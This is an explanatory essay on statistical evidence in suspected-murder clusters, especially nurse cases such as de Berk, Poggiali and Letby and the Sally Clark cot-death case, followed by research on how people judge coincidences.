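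A theorem by Gábor Hofer-Szabó and colleagues shows that, for any finite set of correlations, events can be added to the mathematical model that meet Reichenbach's conditions for being their common causes. This is a weak defence of Reichenbach, because if such an event is available for every correlation, finding one is no evidence of a real common cause. In Sober's figures, for example, let C be the event that the year is one of the last four. The sea level and the price of bread are both always above average when C occurs and never when it does not, so C meets all of Reichenbach's conditions, but the date does not cause either to rise.

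Prosecutors can run into the same difficulty with motives. Suppose the landlord's debts have grown steadily for 20 years while his wiring has aged. Most of his fires will probably have occurred when he was deepest in debt, even if he set none of them. Prosecutors would learn more by checking whether the fires tended to occur just before a large loan was due, because old wiring does not become more dangerous in the week before a repayment.

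## Whether the events in a cluster are independent

The one in a million chance that three of the landlord's ten buildings would burn relied on the fires being independent. Without that assumption, nobody can work out a joint probability from the separate rates alone. The general rule for two events is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A).$$

If A makes no difference to B, the second factor is just P(B), and we can multiply the two separate rates.

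Even a weak connection between rare events can make them far more likely to occur together. Suppose that 1 family in 1,000 carries an inherited defect, and each baby in such a family has a 1 in 20 chance of dying. In all other families, the chance is 1 in 20,000. Overall, about 1 baby in 10,000 dies. Squaring this gives a 1 in 100 million chance that a family with two babies will lose both, but the true figure is about 1 in 400,000, because nearly all the double deaths occur in families with the defect. For a family losing three babies, multiplying the average rates gives a figure that is too small by a factor of 125,000.

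The two babies' deaths are dependent overall, because a first death is a sign that the family has the defect. It raises the second baby's risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 40, even though the correlation coefficient between the deaths is only 0.025. Among families with the defect, and among families without it, the deaths are independent.

### Sally Clark

Sally Clark's first son died in December 1996 and her second in January 1998, both within three months of birth. At her trial in 1999, the paediatrician Roy Meadow gave evidence about cot deaths, sudden deaths of babies for which doctors can find no cause. He put the chance of a cot death at 1 in 8,543 for a family like Clark's, in which nobody smoked, someone earned a wage and the mother was over 26. Squaring this gave about 1 in 73 million for two cot deaths in one such family. The jury convicted Clark of murdering both boys.

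The way the figure of 1 in 8,543 was calculated was a reason not to square it. The average for all families was about 1 in 1,300, and Clark's figure was lower because smoking, income and the mother's age all affect the risk. Two babies in the same family usually share all of these factors. Squaring would be correct only if siblings shared no other risks, but they also share genes and usually a home. Any unknown risk from either would make a second death more likely after a first.

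Muller's *Underestimating the Probability of Coincidence* describes an estimate by Helen Joyce and Barry Lewis that the chance of two natural deaths in one family is about 1 in 130,000. If the first baby's risk is 1 in 1,300, their estimate implies that after a first death the second baby's risk is about 1 in 100, or 13 times the average. If a first death also multiplies the risk by 13 in families like Clark's, the chance of two deaths in such a family is about 1 in 5.6 million.

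The 1 in 130,000 chance of two natural deaths has to be compared with the chance that a mother murders two of her babies. Muller reports that mothers in England and Wales murder fewer than 30 children a year, while there are about 650,000 births. Joyce divided the 30 by ten because double murders are rarer than single ones, which gives 3 in 650,000. The chance of two natural deaths is equal to 5 in 650,000, so the odds are 5 to 3 that both deaths were natural, a probability of 62.5%.

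Dividing by ten was a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The probability that both deaths were natural falls to 14% without the division and rises to 94% if we divide by 100 instead. The mathematician Ray Hill made a similar comparison in 2004 and concluded that double cot deaths are between 4.5 and 9 times as common as double murders.

Dependence also works against the defence, because a mother who has murdered one baby is much more likely than other mothers to murder a second. If we ignored this and squared the murder rate of 30 in 650,000, the chance of a double murder would be about 1 in 470 million, lower than Meadow's figure for two cot deaths. Treating both kinds of death as independent would therefore have favoured Clark.

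These comparisons leave out the medical evidence. The Court of Appeal overturned Clark's convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting her second son might have had an infection.

### One in 342 million

Lucia de Berk came under suspicion in 2001, after a baby died suddenly at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. Colleagues had been gossiping for months about her childhood and personality. Officials then looked for other deaths and resuscitations during her shifts there and at the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked earlier.

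Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who acted as the court's statistician, assumed that incidents on a ward were independent and equally likely in every shift. The calculation is like marking 8 cards in a pack of 1,029, shuffling the pack and dealing 142 cards to de Berk. The last row of the table gives the probability that she would receive at least as many marked cards as she did.

| | Juliana | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 |
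|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Probability of at least as many | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 73 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers multiplied the Juliana probability by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, to correct for having searched among them. This raised it to about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the three probabilities to get 1 in 342 million.

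The product of the three numbers is not a p-value, although each of them roughly is. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) explains why with an imaginary nurse who works on 100 wards. If her record is ordinary, her p-value on each ward will be about 1/2. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 10³⁰, although nothing unusual has happened. Elffers's method can therefore make a nurse look guilty just because she has worked on many wards.

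Ronald Fisher devised a way to combine independent p-values that avoids this. If chance alone is at work, a p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so we can calculate how often the product of several such numbers would be as small as the one observed. For three p-values with product *x*, the answer is

$$x\left(1 + L + \frac{L^2}{2}\right), \quad \text{where } L = -\ln x.$$

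Three p-values of 1/2 have a product of 1/8, but their combined p-value is 0.66, which is unremarkable, as it should be. For de Berk, *L* is 19.65 and the bracket is about 214, so the combined p-value is about 1 in 1.6 million. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2022), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, say Fisher's method would have given 1 in a thousand, but Elffers's three figures do not give that result.

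A figure of 1 in 1.6 million would still have alarmed the court. The problems in the data and assumptions behind the p-values were more serious than the obvious mistake of multiplying them.

The Juliana incidents had drawn attention to de Berk in the first place, so Meester and colleagues left them out. They also corrected the number of her shifts on ward 41 from one to three. Treating the two Red Cross wards as one gave a p-value of 0.4%. But de Berk worked mostly on ward 42, where incidents were about three times as frequent, so she would have seen more incidents than average even if she had no effect on them. Allowing for the difference between the wards raised the p-value to 2.2%.

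The counts were also unreliable. According to Gill and colleagues, the people who compiled the Juliana data were in a hurry and already believed they were dealing with a serial killer. They left out incidents they considered explained. One incident initially attributed to de Berk turned out to have happened while she was on holiday. Some medical experts had classified incidents as inexplicable because she was there. Her presence therefore made an incident more likely to be listed, even if it had no effect on the patients.

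Multiplying likelihood ratios requires a similar assumption, that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent under each hypothesis. Meester and colleagues describe an attempt by the econometrician Aart de Vos to weigh the whole case with Bayes' rule. He started with prior odds of 1 to 100,000 that de Berk was guilty. He multiplied these by 7,000 for the number of incidents, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 5 for a diary entry about giving in to a compulsion, and 1/2 because she never confessed. This gave odds of 8.75 to 1 in favor of guilt, a probability of about 90%.

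These numbers were largely guesses, as Meester and colleagues complain, and the evidence may not have been independent. The diary entry seemed sinister because a patient had died on the day she wrote it. The more deaths an innocent nurse witnesses, the more likely one is to fall on the same day as an odd remark in her diary. De Vos's estimate of the probability of guilt also depended heavily on the toxicology, and drops to 15% without it.

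A court convicted de Berk in 2003, and in 2004 an appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders. The appeal judges denied relying on any statistical calculation. But once they accepted the toxicological evidence of one killing, they needed much less evidence to conclude that the other incidents were also crimes. Judges acquitted her at a retrial in 2010, after the toxicological argument had been discredited.

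### Nurses with different rates

Elffers also assumed that all innocent nurses have the same chance of an incident per shift. If they don't, their incident counts will be overdispersed, with more very high and very low totals than a constant rate would produce.

Suppose half the nurses in a hospital average one incident a year and the other half average five, only because they care for different patients. The overall average is three. If every nurse had a rate of three and incidents followed a Poisson process, about 1 nurse in 900 would have ten or more in a year. With the two rates, about 1 in 63 would, and almost all of them would be from the higher-rate group.

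Statisticians measure the spread of the counts by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In a Poisson process with a constant rate, the variance equals the mean, which is 3 here. When rates differ, the variance of the rates comes on top:

$$\text{variance of counts} = \text{mean rate} + \text{variance of rates} = 3 + 4 = 7.$$

Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, applied this idea to her case. Combining all three wards, de Berk had 14 of the 27 incidents in 201 of the 1,734 shifts. On Elffers's assumptions, the probability of at least 14 is about 1 in 3.8 million. Gill and colleagues supposed instead that nurses' rates follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) equals the mean. An average nurse would then expect 3.13 incidents in 201 shifts, and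 the probability of at least 14 is

$$\left(\frac{3.13}{1 + 3.13}\right)^{14} \approx \frac{1}{49}.$$

Part of this change arises because Elffers took the total of 27 incidents as fixed, whereas Gill and colleagues let de Berk's count vary freely. Even with the same rate for every nurse, their model would give about 1 in 183,000. The table shows how much the probability depends on the variation in rates. Its middle row uses a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential.

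| Standard deviation of nurses' rates | Probability of at least 14 incidents |
|---|---|
| Zero | 1 in 183,000 |
| Half the mean | 1 in 720 |
| Equal to the mean | 1 in 49 |

Gill and colleagues assume quite a lot of variation between nurses, though they call it modest. Under this assumption, if you pick two nurses at random, there is a two in three chance that one has at least twice the rate of the other. They had no measurements to support this. Doctors told them that nurses were interchangeable as far as emergencies were concerned, but nurses disagreed. One reason is that a nurse decides whether to call a doctor, and an event that nobody calls a doctor about is unlikely to count as an incident. The 1 in 49 figure is therefore better as a warning about Elffers's assumption than as an estimate of how likely de Berk's record was.

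Counting any incidents missing from the records would raise the probability further. Nobody at Juliana recorded an incident in any of the 887 shifts that de Berk did not work. Gill and colleagues calculate that, even on Elffers's assumptions, the Juliana probability rises from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 30,000 if staff forgot or left out four incidents, and to 1 in 1,889 with eight. In the model with varying rates, adding six incidents to other nurses' shifts raises the probability from 1 in 49 to about 1 in 26. Green and colleagues say the probability of so many deaths by chance may be as high as 1 in 25.

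Hospitals also differ from one another. In *Rarity of Respiratory Arrest in ED?*, Gill (2014) examined data from British hospitals for the defence of Ben Geen, an English nurse serving a life sentence for murdering two patients and harming 15 others. Three experts had said that patients in emergency departments rarely stop breathing without their hearts stopping first. In 12 hospitals, Gill found a monthly average of 0.46 such respiratory arrests that led to a transfer to critical care, compared with 2.2 cardio-respiratory arrests.

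If these rates were the same in every hospital and month, and arrests were independent, respiratory arrests would outnumber cardio-respiratory arrests in about 6% of months. They did so in 94 of the 415 months of hospital data, or 23%. Some of the excess may come from inconsistent records, since Gill notes that staff alerted to a kind of event may start to classify more cases that way. The frequency of such months makes an unusual run of respiratory arrests weaker evidence against Geen, though it does not show that he is innocent.

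### Latex, milk and mornings

When several deaths have a shared cause, investigators can mistake its effects for separate pieces of evidence. The new latex products in Toronto may have contributed to the babies' deaths, and Green and colleagues suggest that they could also have put substances related to digoxin, a heart drug, into the babies' bodies. If so, signs of the drug would not be independent evidence of poisoning, because the latex products could explain both those signs and the deaths.

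A change of milk formula, like the one in England, should affect babies whichever nurse is on duty, whereas a murderous nurse can only harm those she can reach. But comparing the death rate before and after a nurse arrives cannot separate her effect from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. De Berk qualified for harder tasks around the time her hospital began moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward.

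Even an unchanging routine can link a nurse to deaths. Daniela Poggiali worked on wards for elderly and terminally ill patients in Lugo, Italy, and two experts for the prosecution argued that the high death rate in her presence could not be due to chance. Dotto, Gill and Mortera (2021), in *Statistical analyses in the case of an Italian nurse*, point out that most deaths there occurred in the morning, when full-time nurses like Poggiali did most of their work. (Gill and Mortera had testified for the defence.)

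Suppose a ward averages 0.5 deaths in a morning shift, 0.3 in an afternoon shift and 0.2 at night. A nurse who works three mornings, one afternoon and one night a week will see an average of 0.4 deaths per shift, while the shifts she doesn't work average about 0.31. The death rate is 28% higher when she is present, although she has done nothing to cause it.

This cannot be the whole explanation for Poggiali's record. She was on duty for 191 deaths, while eight colleagues who worked about as many hours were each on duty for between 104 and 126. Mornings explain the gap only if she worked many more of them than her colleagues did.

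Dotto and colleagues offer other explanations. Doctors recorded when they certified a death, often rounding to the hour or half hour, and recorded deaths peaked at 7 a.m., when the night and morning shifts overlapped. A nurse who arrived early and left late would therefore seem to be present at more deaths. Many of the deaths during Poggiali's shifts were also in winter, when deaths overall were most frequent. The prosecution's experts treated the fall in deaths after she left as evidence against her, but by then the hospital was also admitting far fewer patients after bad publicity. An appeal court acquitted her of two murders in October 2021.

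### What would settle the question

To find out whether incidents were independent of a nurse's presence, investigators would need records of every shift over several years, including when each nurse actually arrived and left. They would also need to know how many patients were on the ward and how ill they were. The list of incidents should include those that seem to have an innocent explanation and identify the patient each time, since one very sick patient can have several incidents. Green and colleagues recommend that the pathologists who decide which deaths are suspicious should not know whether the suspect had access to the patient.

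Investigators could then compare each nurse's shifts with shifts of the same kind on the same ward in the same month. To see how often chance would produce an equally extreme record, they could use a computer to swap comparable rosters between nurses thousands of times, keeping runs of night shifts together and noting the worst record each time. If chance rarely produces a record as extreme as one nurse's actual record, the equal-risk hypothesis is doubtful. This would not establish design, because the nurse may have been caring for sicker patients or making honest mistakes.

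For cot deaths, the missing quantity is P(B | A), the risk to a second baby after a first has died. Researchers can estimate it by following many families that have lost one baby, but they would have to investigate both deaths whenever a second baby died, because some apparent cot deaths could be murders.

In de Berk's case, much of the necessary information was missing. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) notes that the Juliana ward had 26 other nurses, but no individual figures were available for them. For the Red Cross Hospital, even the number of other nurses was unknown.

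## How likely intent was beforehand, and what else supports it

Suppose that investigators had every record missing from Lucia de Berk's case, and that a sound calculation gave an innocent nurse a one in a million chance of such a cluster. They would still need to know how rare murderous nurses are. Green and colleagues estimate perhaps a dozen proven cases a year of healthcare workers murdering patients, out of hundreds of millions of workers worldwide. Without other evidence, the prior odds that any one worker is a killer are therefore one to several million. Coincidence might still be the better explanation even if a cluster were a million times more probable under murder than under chance.

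Suppose that 12 of 240 million healthcare workers murder patients each year, and that each killer's patients die in a cluster as large as the one observed. Suppose also that one innocent worker in a million has an equally large cluster by chance. Each year there would be 12 clusters due to murder and 240 due to chance, so the probability that a worker with such a cluster is a killer is 12 in 252, or about 5%. A court that convicted people on the cluster alone would imprison 20 innocent workers for every killer.

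### Choosing the population

The rate of 12 in 240 million is per year, so about 1 worker in 670,000 would become a killer over a 30-year career. Using the career-long rate raises the prior odds of guilt by a factor of 30, but it doesn't change the posterior odds if each killer is active for only one year. There is then a 1 in 30 chance that a killer's active year is the one under investigation, so the likelihood ratio falls by the same factor. If killers are typically active for several years before they are caught, more of them are active at any one time, and the odds of guilt are higher.

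Proven cases are also an imperfect guide to how many killers there are. If the authorities catch only one in ten, there are 120 killers a year and the probability of guilt in the example rises from 5% to 33%. But some of the people convicted may be innocent, as de Berk was.

An investigator might take the base rate from a narrower population, such as intensive care nurses, who have more opportunity to kill somebody unnoticed. That rate may well be higher, but courts have convicted so few of these nurses that nobody can measure it precisely. A feature that defines the population can't also count as evidence. If the prior odds come from nurses whose patients die unusually often, they already reflect the cluster of deaths, and multiplying them by the cluster's likelihood ratio would count it twice.

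Green and colleagues suggest that, before considering any evidence, a court should give the suspect the same odds of guilt as any other potential suspect. They regard this as one way to formalise the presumption of innocence. In most murder trials, everyone agrees that there was a murder, so if 50 people could have committed it, the odds against each of them start at 49 to 1. With a cluster of hospital deaths, it is also uncertain whether there was a murder at all, so the starting odds against guilt are much longer.

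People who can't agree on the base rate of murder can still work out how high it would have to be to support a conclusion of murder. The table shows this for a cluster that is a million times more probable under murder than under chance.

| Base rate of murderers | Probability of murder rather than chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9% |
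| 1 in 100 million | 1% |

Someone who, on this evidence, is 99% sure that the nurse is guilty must think that about 1 nurse in 10,000 is a murderer. A country with 500,000 nurses would then have 50 murderers among them, more than four times Green and colleagues' estimate of the cases proven worldwide each year. The table also leaves out shared causes, such as sicker patients or staff shortages, which are much more common than murder.

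### Jane Bolding

Some p-values are so small that no reasonable base rate could outweigh them. Jane Bolding, an intensive care nurse in Maryland, went on trial in 1988 for killing three patients and trying to kill two others with injections of potassium chloride. She had been the primary nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. Epidemiologists from the US Centers for Disease Control calculated that her patients were 47.5 times as likely to have a cardiac arrest as other nurses' patients. One of them testified that the probability of this happening by chance was about 1 in 100 trillion.

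If we treat that as a likelihood ratio of 100 trillion and start from odds of 1 to 20 million, the posterior odds are 5 million to 1 in favour of murder over chance. The rarity of murderous nurses is therefore not enough to offset the figure. Yet the judge, who heard the case without a jury, acquitted her. He held that the State had at most placed her at the scene, and that the statistics did not link her to a criminal act.

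There was little other evidence against her. Nobody testified to seeing her inject a patient with potassium chloride. She had reportedly confessed to two killings during a 23-hour interrogation, but she later retracted the confession, and a judge excluded it because the interrogators had used illegal coercion. Post-mortem examinations found more potassium than normal but could not establish that poisoning was the cause.

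High potassium is weaker evidence of poisoning than it sounds, because the concentration in the fluid of the eye depends on how long ago the patient died. At the first trial of Daniela Poggiali, the Italian nurse, a pathologist predicted what the concentration should have been. The patient's was higher, so the court sentenced Poggiali to life imprisonment. The prediction came from an unrepresentative sample and had no margin of error. In a better analysis that included one, the patient's concentration was within the margin, so it did not support poisoning.

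The figure of 1 in 100 trillion is evidence only against the hypothesis that Bolding's patients had the same risk as everyone else's. If she caused the excess, she probably caused almost all of the arrests, since only about one in 47 would have happened anyway. Whether she caused it is harder to establish. Her lawyers offered other explanations, though a 47.5-fold difference is far larger than busy morning shifts would normally produce. The epidemiologists reported that the epidemic of arrests ended when she left the unit, but other things may have changed at the same time. The judge did not need to explain the excess to acquit her.

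### Harold Shipman's forgeries

The case against Harold Shipman also began with an unusually high number of deaths. Police investigated in 1998 and did not find enough evidence to charge him. They later learned that someone had altered the wills of some of his former patients to leave assets to him instead of their families. They then found evidence that he had given lethal doses of sedatives to healthy patients and changed their medical records to make them look ill. Investigators suspected that he had killed as many as 250 people.

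The table shows how such evidence can add up, starting from prior odds of 1 to 20 million. The likelihood ratios, which compare murder with innocent bad luck, are invented.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of murder afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Excess deaths | 1,000,000 | 1 to 20 |
| Lethal doses of sedatives | 500 | 25 to 1 |
| Altered medical records | 20 | 500 to 1 |
| Altered wills | 100 | 50,000 to 1 |

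The excess deaths have by far the largest ratio, but alone they leave murder improbable. Together, the other three rows multiply the odds by a further million.

This calculation requires the items to be conditionally independent, and the last two may not be. A doctor who robs his patients by forging their wills might also forge medical records without killing anyone. Once a court has heard about the forged wills, the forged records are less surprising even if he is not a murderer, so the court should use a ratio lower than 20 for them. How much lower depends on what the records say, since a thief who hadn't killed anyone would have little reason to invent illnesses for healthy people.

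The items also help rule out different explanations. A doctor who kept miscalculating doses would cause excess deaths and leave lethal levels of sedatives, and he might falsify records to hide his mistakes, but he would not have arranged to inherit from the victims. The altered wills are therefore especially valuable as evidence of intent, even though their ratio is far from the largest in the table.

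### Searches that find nothing

If finding an altered will raises the odds of murder, then looking carefully and finding nothing must lower them. Let *d* be the probability that a search would turn up incriminating evidence if the suspect is guilty, and *f* the probability that it would turn up something similar if the suspect is innocent. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

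For a thorough search, *d* might be 90% and *f* 5%. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11, which makes the odds of guilt nine or ten times lower. For a superficial search with a *d* of 30% and the same *f*, the ratio is 0.74 and the odds barely change. The first investigation of Shipman shows why this difference matters, because it did not find enough evidence to charge him even though he was guilty.

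Investigators also have to report the checks that found nothing unusual. Suppose they make 20 independent checks on a nurse's finances, diary, internet searches and so on. Each has a 60% chance of revealing something odd if she is a murderer and a 20% chance if she is not. An odd finding therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 3, and an unremarkable one halves them. An innocent nurse can expect about four odd findings and 16 unremarkable ones, which together lower the odds by a factor of about 800. If the prosecution mentions only the four odd findings, they appear to raise the odds by a factor of 81.

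### Counting the cluster twice

Investigators of a cluster usually know who the suspect is when they decide which deaths are suspicious. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues asked forensic pathologists to evaluate the hypothetical death of a child. The pathologists were more likely to call it homicide when the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than when the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Some commentators defended the pathologists, arguing that information about the carer is relevant.

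Relevant information can still mislead if it is counted twice. Suppose a roster raises the odds of murder by a factor of 1,000, and a pathologist takes this into account when calling the deaths suspicious. A jury that combines the pathologist's opinion with the roster will multiply by 1,000 twice, making the odds 1,000 times too high.

Green and colleagues give an example in which administrators suspect an innocent nurse. A ward treats 1,000 patients a year, and its death rate doubles from 10% to 20% because of changes in patients, staffing or procedures. The nurse was hired just before the rise. Fair reviewers would call 10% of deaths suspicious in both years, but reviewers who know about her may call 15% suspicious after she arrived and only 5% before.

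| | Deaths | Suspicious, fair review | Suspicious, biased review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before she arrived | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Year after she arrived | 200 | 20 | 30 |
| Increase | 2 times | 2 times | 6 times |

The sixfold increase arose because the number of deaths doubled, which she did not cause, and the share of them that the reviewers found suspicious tripled.

Green and colleagues report p-values of 59% for the fair review and 0.7% for the biased one. Their test compares the shares of deaths that were suspicious, such as 5 in 100 against 30 in 200, so it doesn't account for the increase in deaths. Using the same test to compare suspicious deaths per patient gives p-values of about 5% and 0.001%. The bias makes an innocent nurse look worse in both comparisons.

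Smaller errors can also change the result. Their second example has 16 suspicious deaths in 45 shifts. After allowing for the higher death rate in the mornings, the p-value for the nurse's presence is 38%, but it falls to 3% if reviewers add two deaths to her shifts and remove two from the others.

Bias can affect other decisions too. Investigators may assume that a suspect could have harmed a patient hours before the patient died, but for deaths that occurred while she was away, consider only the nurses on duty at the time. Hospital managers may prefer to blame one bad employee rather than their own staffing decisions. Green and colleagues also warn about stereotypes, such as the idea that nurses who dress like goths are more likely to be murderers.

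Telling experts to be objective does not reliably prevent this, so Green and colleagues recommend blinding them. A lead investigator knows the whole case and gives each specialist only the information their task requires. Toxicologists test samples without knowing which patients the suspect could have reached. Pathologists record their conclusions about each death before they learn who was on duty.

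Many American forensic pathologists have objected to working this way in routine cases, because any detail might be medically relevant. That is a reasonable argument for giving the specialists the patient's full medical history, but not the nurses' rosters. The specialists also need to examine deaths from other people's shifts, because they can easily guess what the investigators suspect if every file comes from one nurse's shifts.

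In the example, blinding would reduce the sixfold increase back to a twofold one. Investigators would still have to look for changes in the patients and the ward that might explain why deaths had doubled.

### Lucy Letby

Lucy Letby, an English neonatal nurse, is serving 15 whole-life orders for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at the Countess of Chester Hospital between June 2015 and June 2016, according to BBC News' *Lucy Letby inquiry report publication pushed back* (2025). She says she is innocent.

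Prosecutors at Lucy Letby's trial showed the jury a chart of the nurses on duty during a series of deaths and collapses. According to Head Topics' *Questions Surrounding Lucy Letby Conviction And Evidence*, a digest of press coverage, Letby was present at all 25.

How much this proves depends on how the investigators chose the events. Suppose Letby worked a third of all shifts, and doctors identified 25 attacks without knowing who had been on duty. If she had nothing to do with the attacks, and they were independent and equally likely in every shift, the probability that she would be present at all 25 is about 1 in 850 billion. But suppose instead that there were 75 deaths and collapses, none of them deliberate, and the investigators listed only those that happened in her shifts. The list would then have about 25 events, and she would have been present at all of them. The same would be true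 of any other nurse who worked as often, if the list were made from that nurse's shifts.

The British magazine Private Eye argues that the jury did not hear about all the other deaths on the unit, or from a statistical expert who could explain how much death rates vary by chance. It also argues that some of the deaths could be linked to a particular doctor or to a lack of expert cover at night, and that faulty swipe-card data made it uncertain when Letby was alone with the babies.

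The prosecution used the chart to show that Letby had the opportunity to commit the crimes, and medical witnesses to show that somebody had harmed the babies. It did not rely on a calculated probability like the one in de Berk's case. If the medical evidence is sound, her presence at every attack is very strong evidence of who was responsible, but the chart cannot make up for unsound medical evidence.

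The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case* acknowledges that some members have concerns, but takes no position on whether Letby is guilty.

The insulin evidence is particularly important because a blood test could reveal poisoning without reference to the nurses' shifts. Private Eye points to a third suspected insulin poisoning that the jury never heard about. Investigators dropped that case after doctors diagnosed the baby with hyperinsulinism, a condition in which the body makes too much insulin. This raises the question of how reliably the investigators could recognise poisoning, though it does not explain the test results in the cases that reached the jury.

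A doctor, Ravi Jayaram, also told the jury he had seen Letby standing by a deteriorating baby without calling for help. Prosecutors cited notes she had written after coming under suspicion. The weight of the notes depends on how likely an innocent nurse in that position would be to write something similar.

Other doctors dispute the medical case. Prosecutors used a 1989 study to argue that Letby had injected air into babies, but its co-author Shoo Lee says they misrepresented his findings, according to Head Topics. He assembled a panel of 14 experts, which concluded that she had committed no crime. Her barrister says the defence has submitted 31 reports by 26 experts, according to The Justice Gap's *CPS says no charges against Lucy Letby in relation to further allegations*. The number of reports alone is not a good measure of their strength, because experts who know whose case they are reviewing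 can be biased in either direction.

Deaths on the unit fell after Letby left, but the drop is ambiguous for the same reason as in Poggiali's case. The hospital stopped accepting the most premature babies in 2016, so the patients had changed too.

In January 2026 prosecutors decided that the evidence was insufficient for any of 11 further charges against Lucy Letby, involving nine babies (Crown Prosecution Service, *No criminal charges against Lucy Letby in relation to further allegations*). The police had thought there was enough. Another prosecutor later reviewed the cases of six of the babies at their families' request and upheld the decision (Henrys, 2026, *CPS decision not to charge Lucy Letby over six more babies upheld*). These decisions should lower the odds that the original charges are true only slightly, if at all, because prosecutors can suspect that a crime took place and still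 think they could not prove it.

Letby's convictions still stood on 20 November 2026. Judges had twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, was reviewing her case. The Commission can refer a case to the appeal courts if new evidence or argument creates a real possibility that they will overturn the conviction. It does not decide whether someone is guilty, as The Justice Gap's *CCRC publishes timeline for Letby application* (2026) explains.

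In July 2026 the Commission directed the Metropolitan Police to make enquiries, and the force opened a formal investigation on 21 August. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are understood to be looking at an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his trial evidence. Head Topics identifies the witness as Jayaram. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review in November. They cited reported concerns about the safety of clinical work by Peter Hindmarsh, a prosecution expert on insulin, and an alleged failure to disclose those concerns.

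A public inquiry led by Lady Justice Thirlwall reported in September 2026 that there had been "a complete failure" to protect babies at the hospital. In a parliamentary debate that July, published by Westminster Brief, one speaker had complained that all of the inquiry's questions assumed Letby was guilty. But one of the inquiry's criticisms holds even if she is innocent. Pilling, Barlow and Payne (2026), in *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*, report that nobody at the hospital seemed to have understood that suspicions about a member of staff require action to protect patients. Even a 5% chance that a nurse is killing babies, though far too low to convict her, is more than enough reason to keep her away from patients during an investigation.

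## How well people judge coincidences

Investigations of clusters usually begin when somebody feels that a run of events cannot be an accident. As evidence, the feeling is only as good as people's ability to have it about the right events. If people felt this way about 90% of deliberate clusters and 30% of accidental ones, the feeling would multiply the odds of design by 3. But an investigator who has already weighed the cluster can't add the feeling on top, because the cluster produced it. (A nurse's suspicion might also come from something she saw on the ward and can't put into words, in which case it is worth more.)

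Those percentages are made up, and it would be hard to measure the real ones. Psychologists have instead studied whether people find coincidences more striking when the evidence for a hidden cause is stronger.

### Evidence that falls short

In *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007) define a coincidence as an event that is more probable under an alternative theory than under the one someone currently favours, but not necessarily by enough to overcome the alternative's low prior probability.

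Some coincidences lead to discoveries. *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (Griffiths, 2004) gives the example of Edmond Halley, who noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths. He inferred that they were one comet and predicted that it would return in about 1758, which it did. But a coincidence can also prompt an implausible explanation. On 11 September 2002, a New York lottery game drew the digits 9, 1 and 1, which had a probability of 1 in 1,000. One psychologist suggested that New Yorkers might have caused the result by all thinking the same thing. That theory predicts the draw better than chance does, but almost everything else we know about lotteries counts against it.

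It is tempting to say instead that a coincidence is an event of an unlikely kind. Griffiths points out that four heads in four tosses has a probability of 6.25%, while exactly 15 heads in 23 tosses has a probability of only 5.8%, and nobody is struck by the second. Comparing chance with a rival explains why. Suppose the rival is that something influences the coin, and that every long-run share of heads from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Each possible number of heads in *n* tosses then has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1), so the likelihood ratio for *k* heads is

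$$\frac{P(k \mid \text{influence})}{P(k \mid \text{chance})} = \frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Four heads out of four are 3.2 times as probable under influence as under a fair coin. For 15 heads out of 23, the ratio is 0.71, which slightly favours a fair coin.

### Psychic powers and male rats

Griffiths tested the definition on 101 Stanford undergraduates. Some read that scientists had tossed a fair coin 100 times in front of people who claimed they could influence it with their minds. The others read that scientists had bred 100 rats from mothers treated with drugs meant to affect the sex of their young. Both groups saw the same eight results, which ranged from 47 to 99 heads or males. Within each group, some students rated how likely the psychic power or drug effect was, and others marked each result as "just a coincidence" or "compelling evidence".

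The students needed stronger results to accept psychic powers than to accept the drug effect. The share who called a result a coincidence fell as other students' ratings rose, with a correlation of −0.98. Griffiths worked out which prior probability best fitted each student's choices. The median was 0.04% for psychic powers and 23% for the drugs. The table combines these medians with the formula.

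| Heads or males in 100 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of psychic powers | Probability of a drug effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.13 | 0.005% | 4% |
| 59 | 0.62 | 0.02% | 16% |
| 63 | 3.7 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 70 | 427 | 15% | 99% |
| 87 | 1.8 trillion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

So 70 males should convince almost anyone about the drug, and 70 heads should leave most people doubtful about the psychic. The students responded roughly this way.

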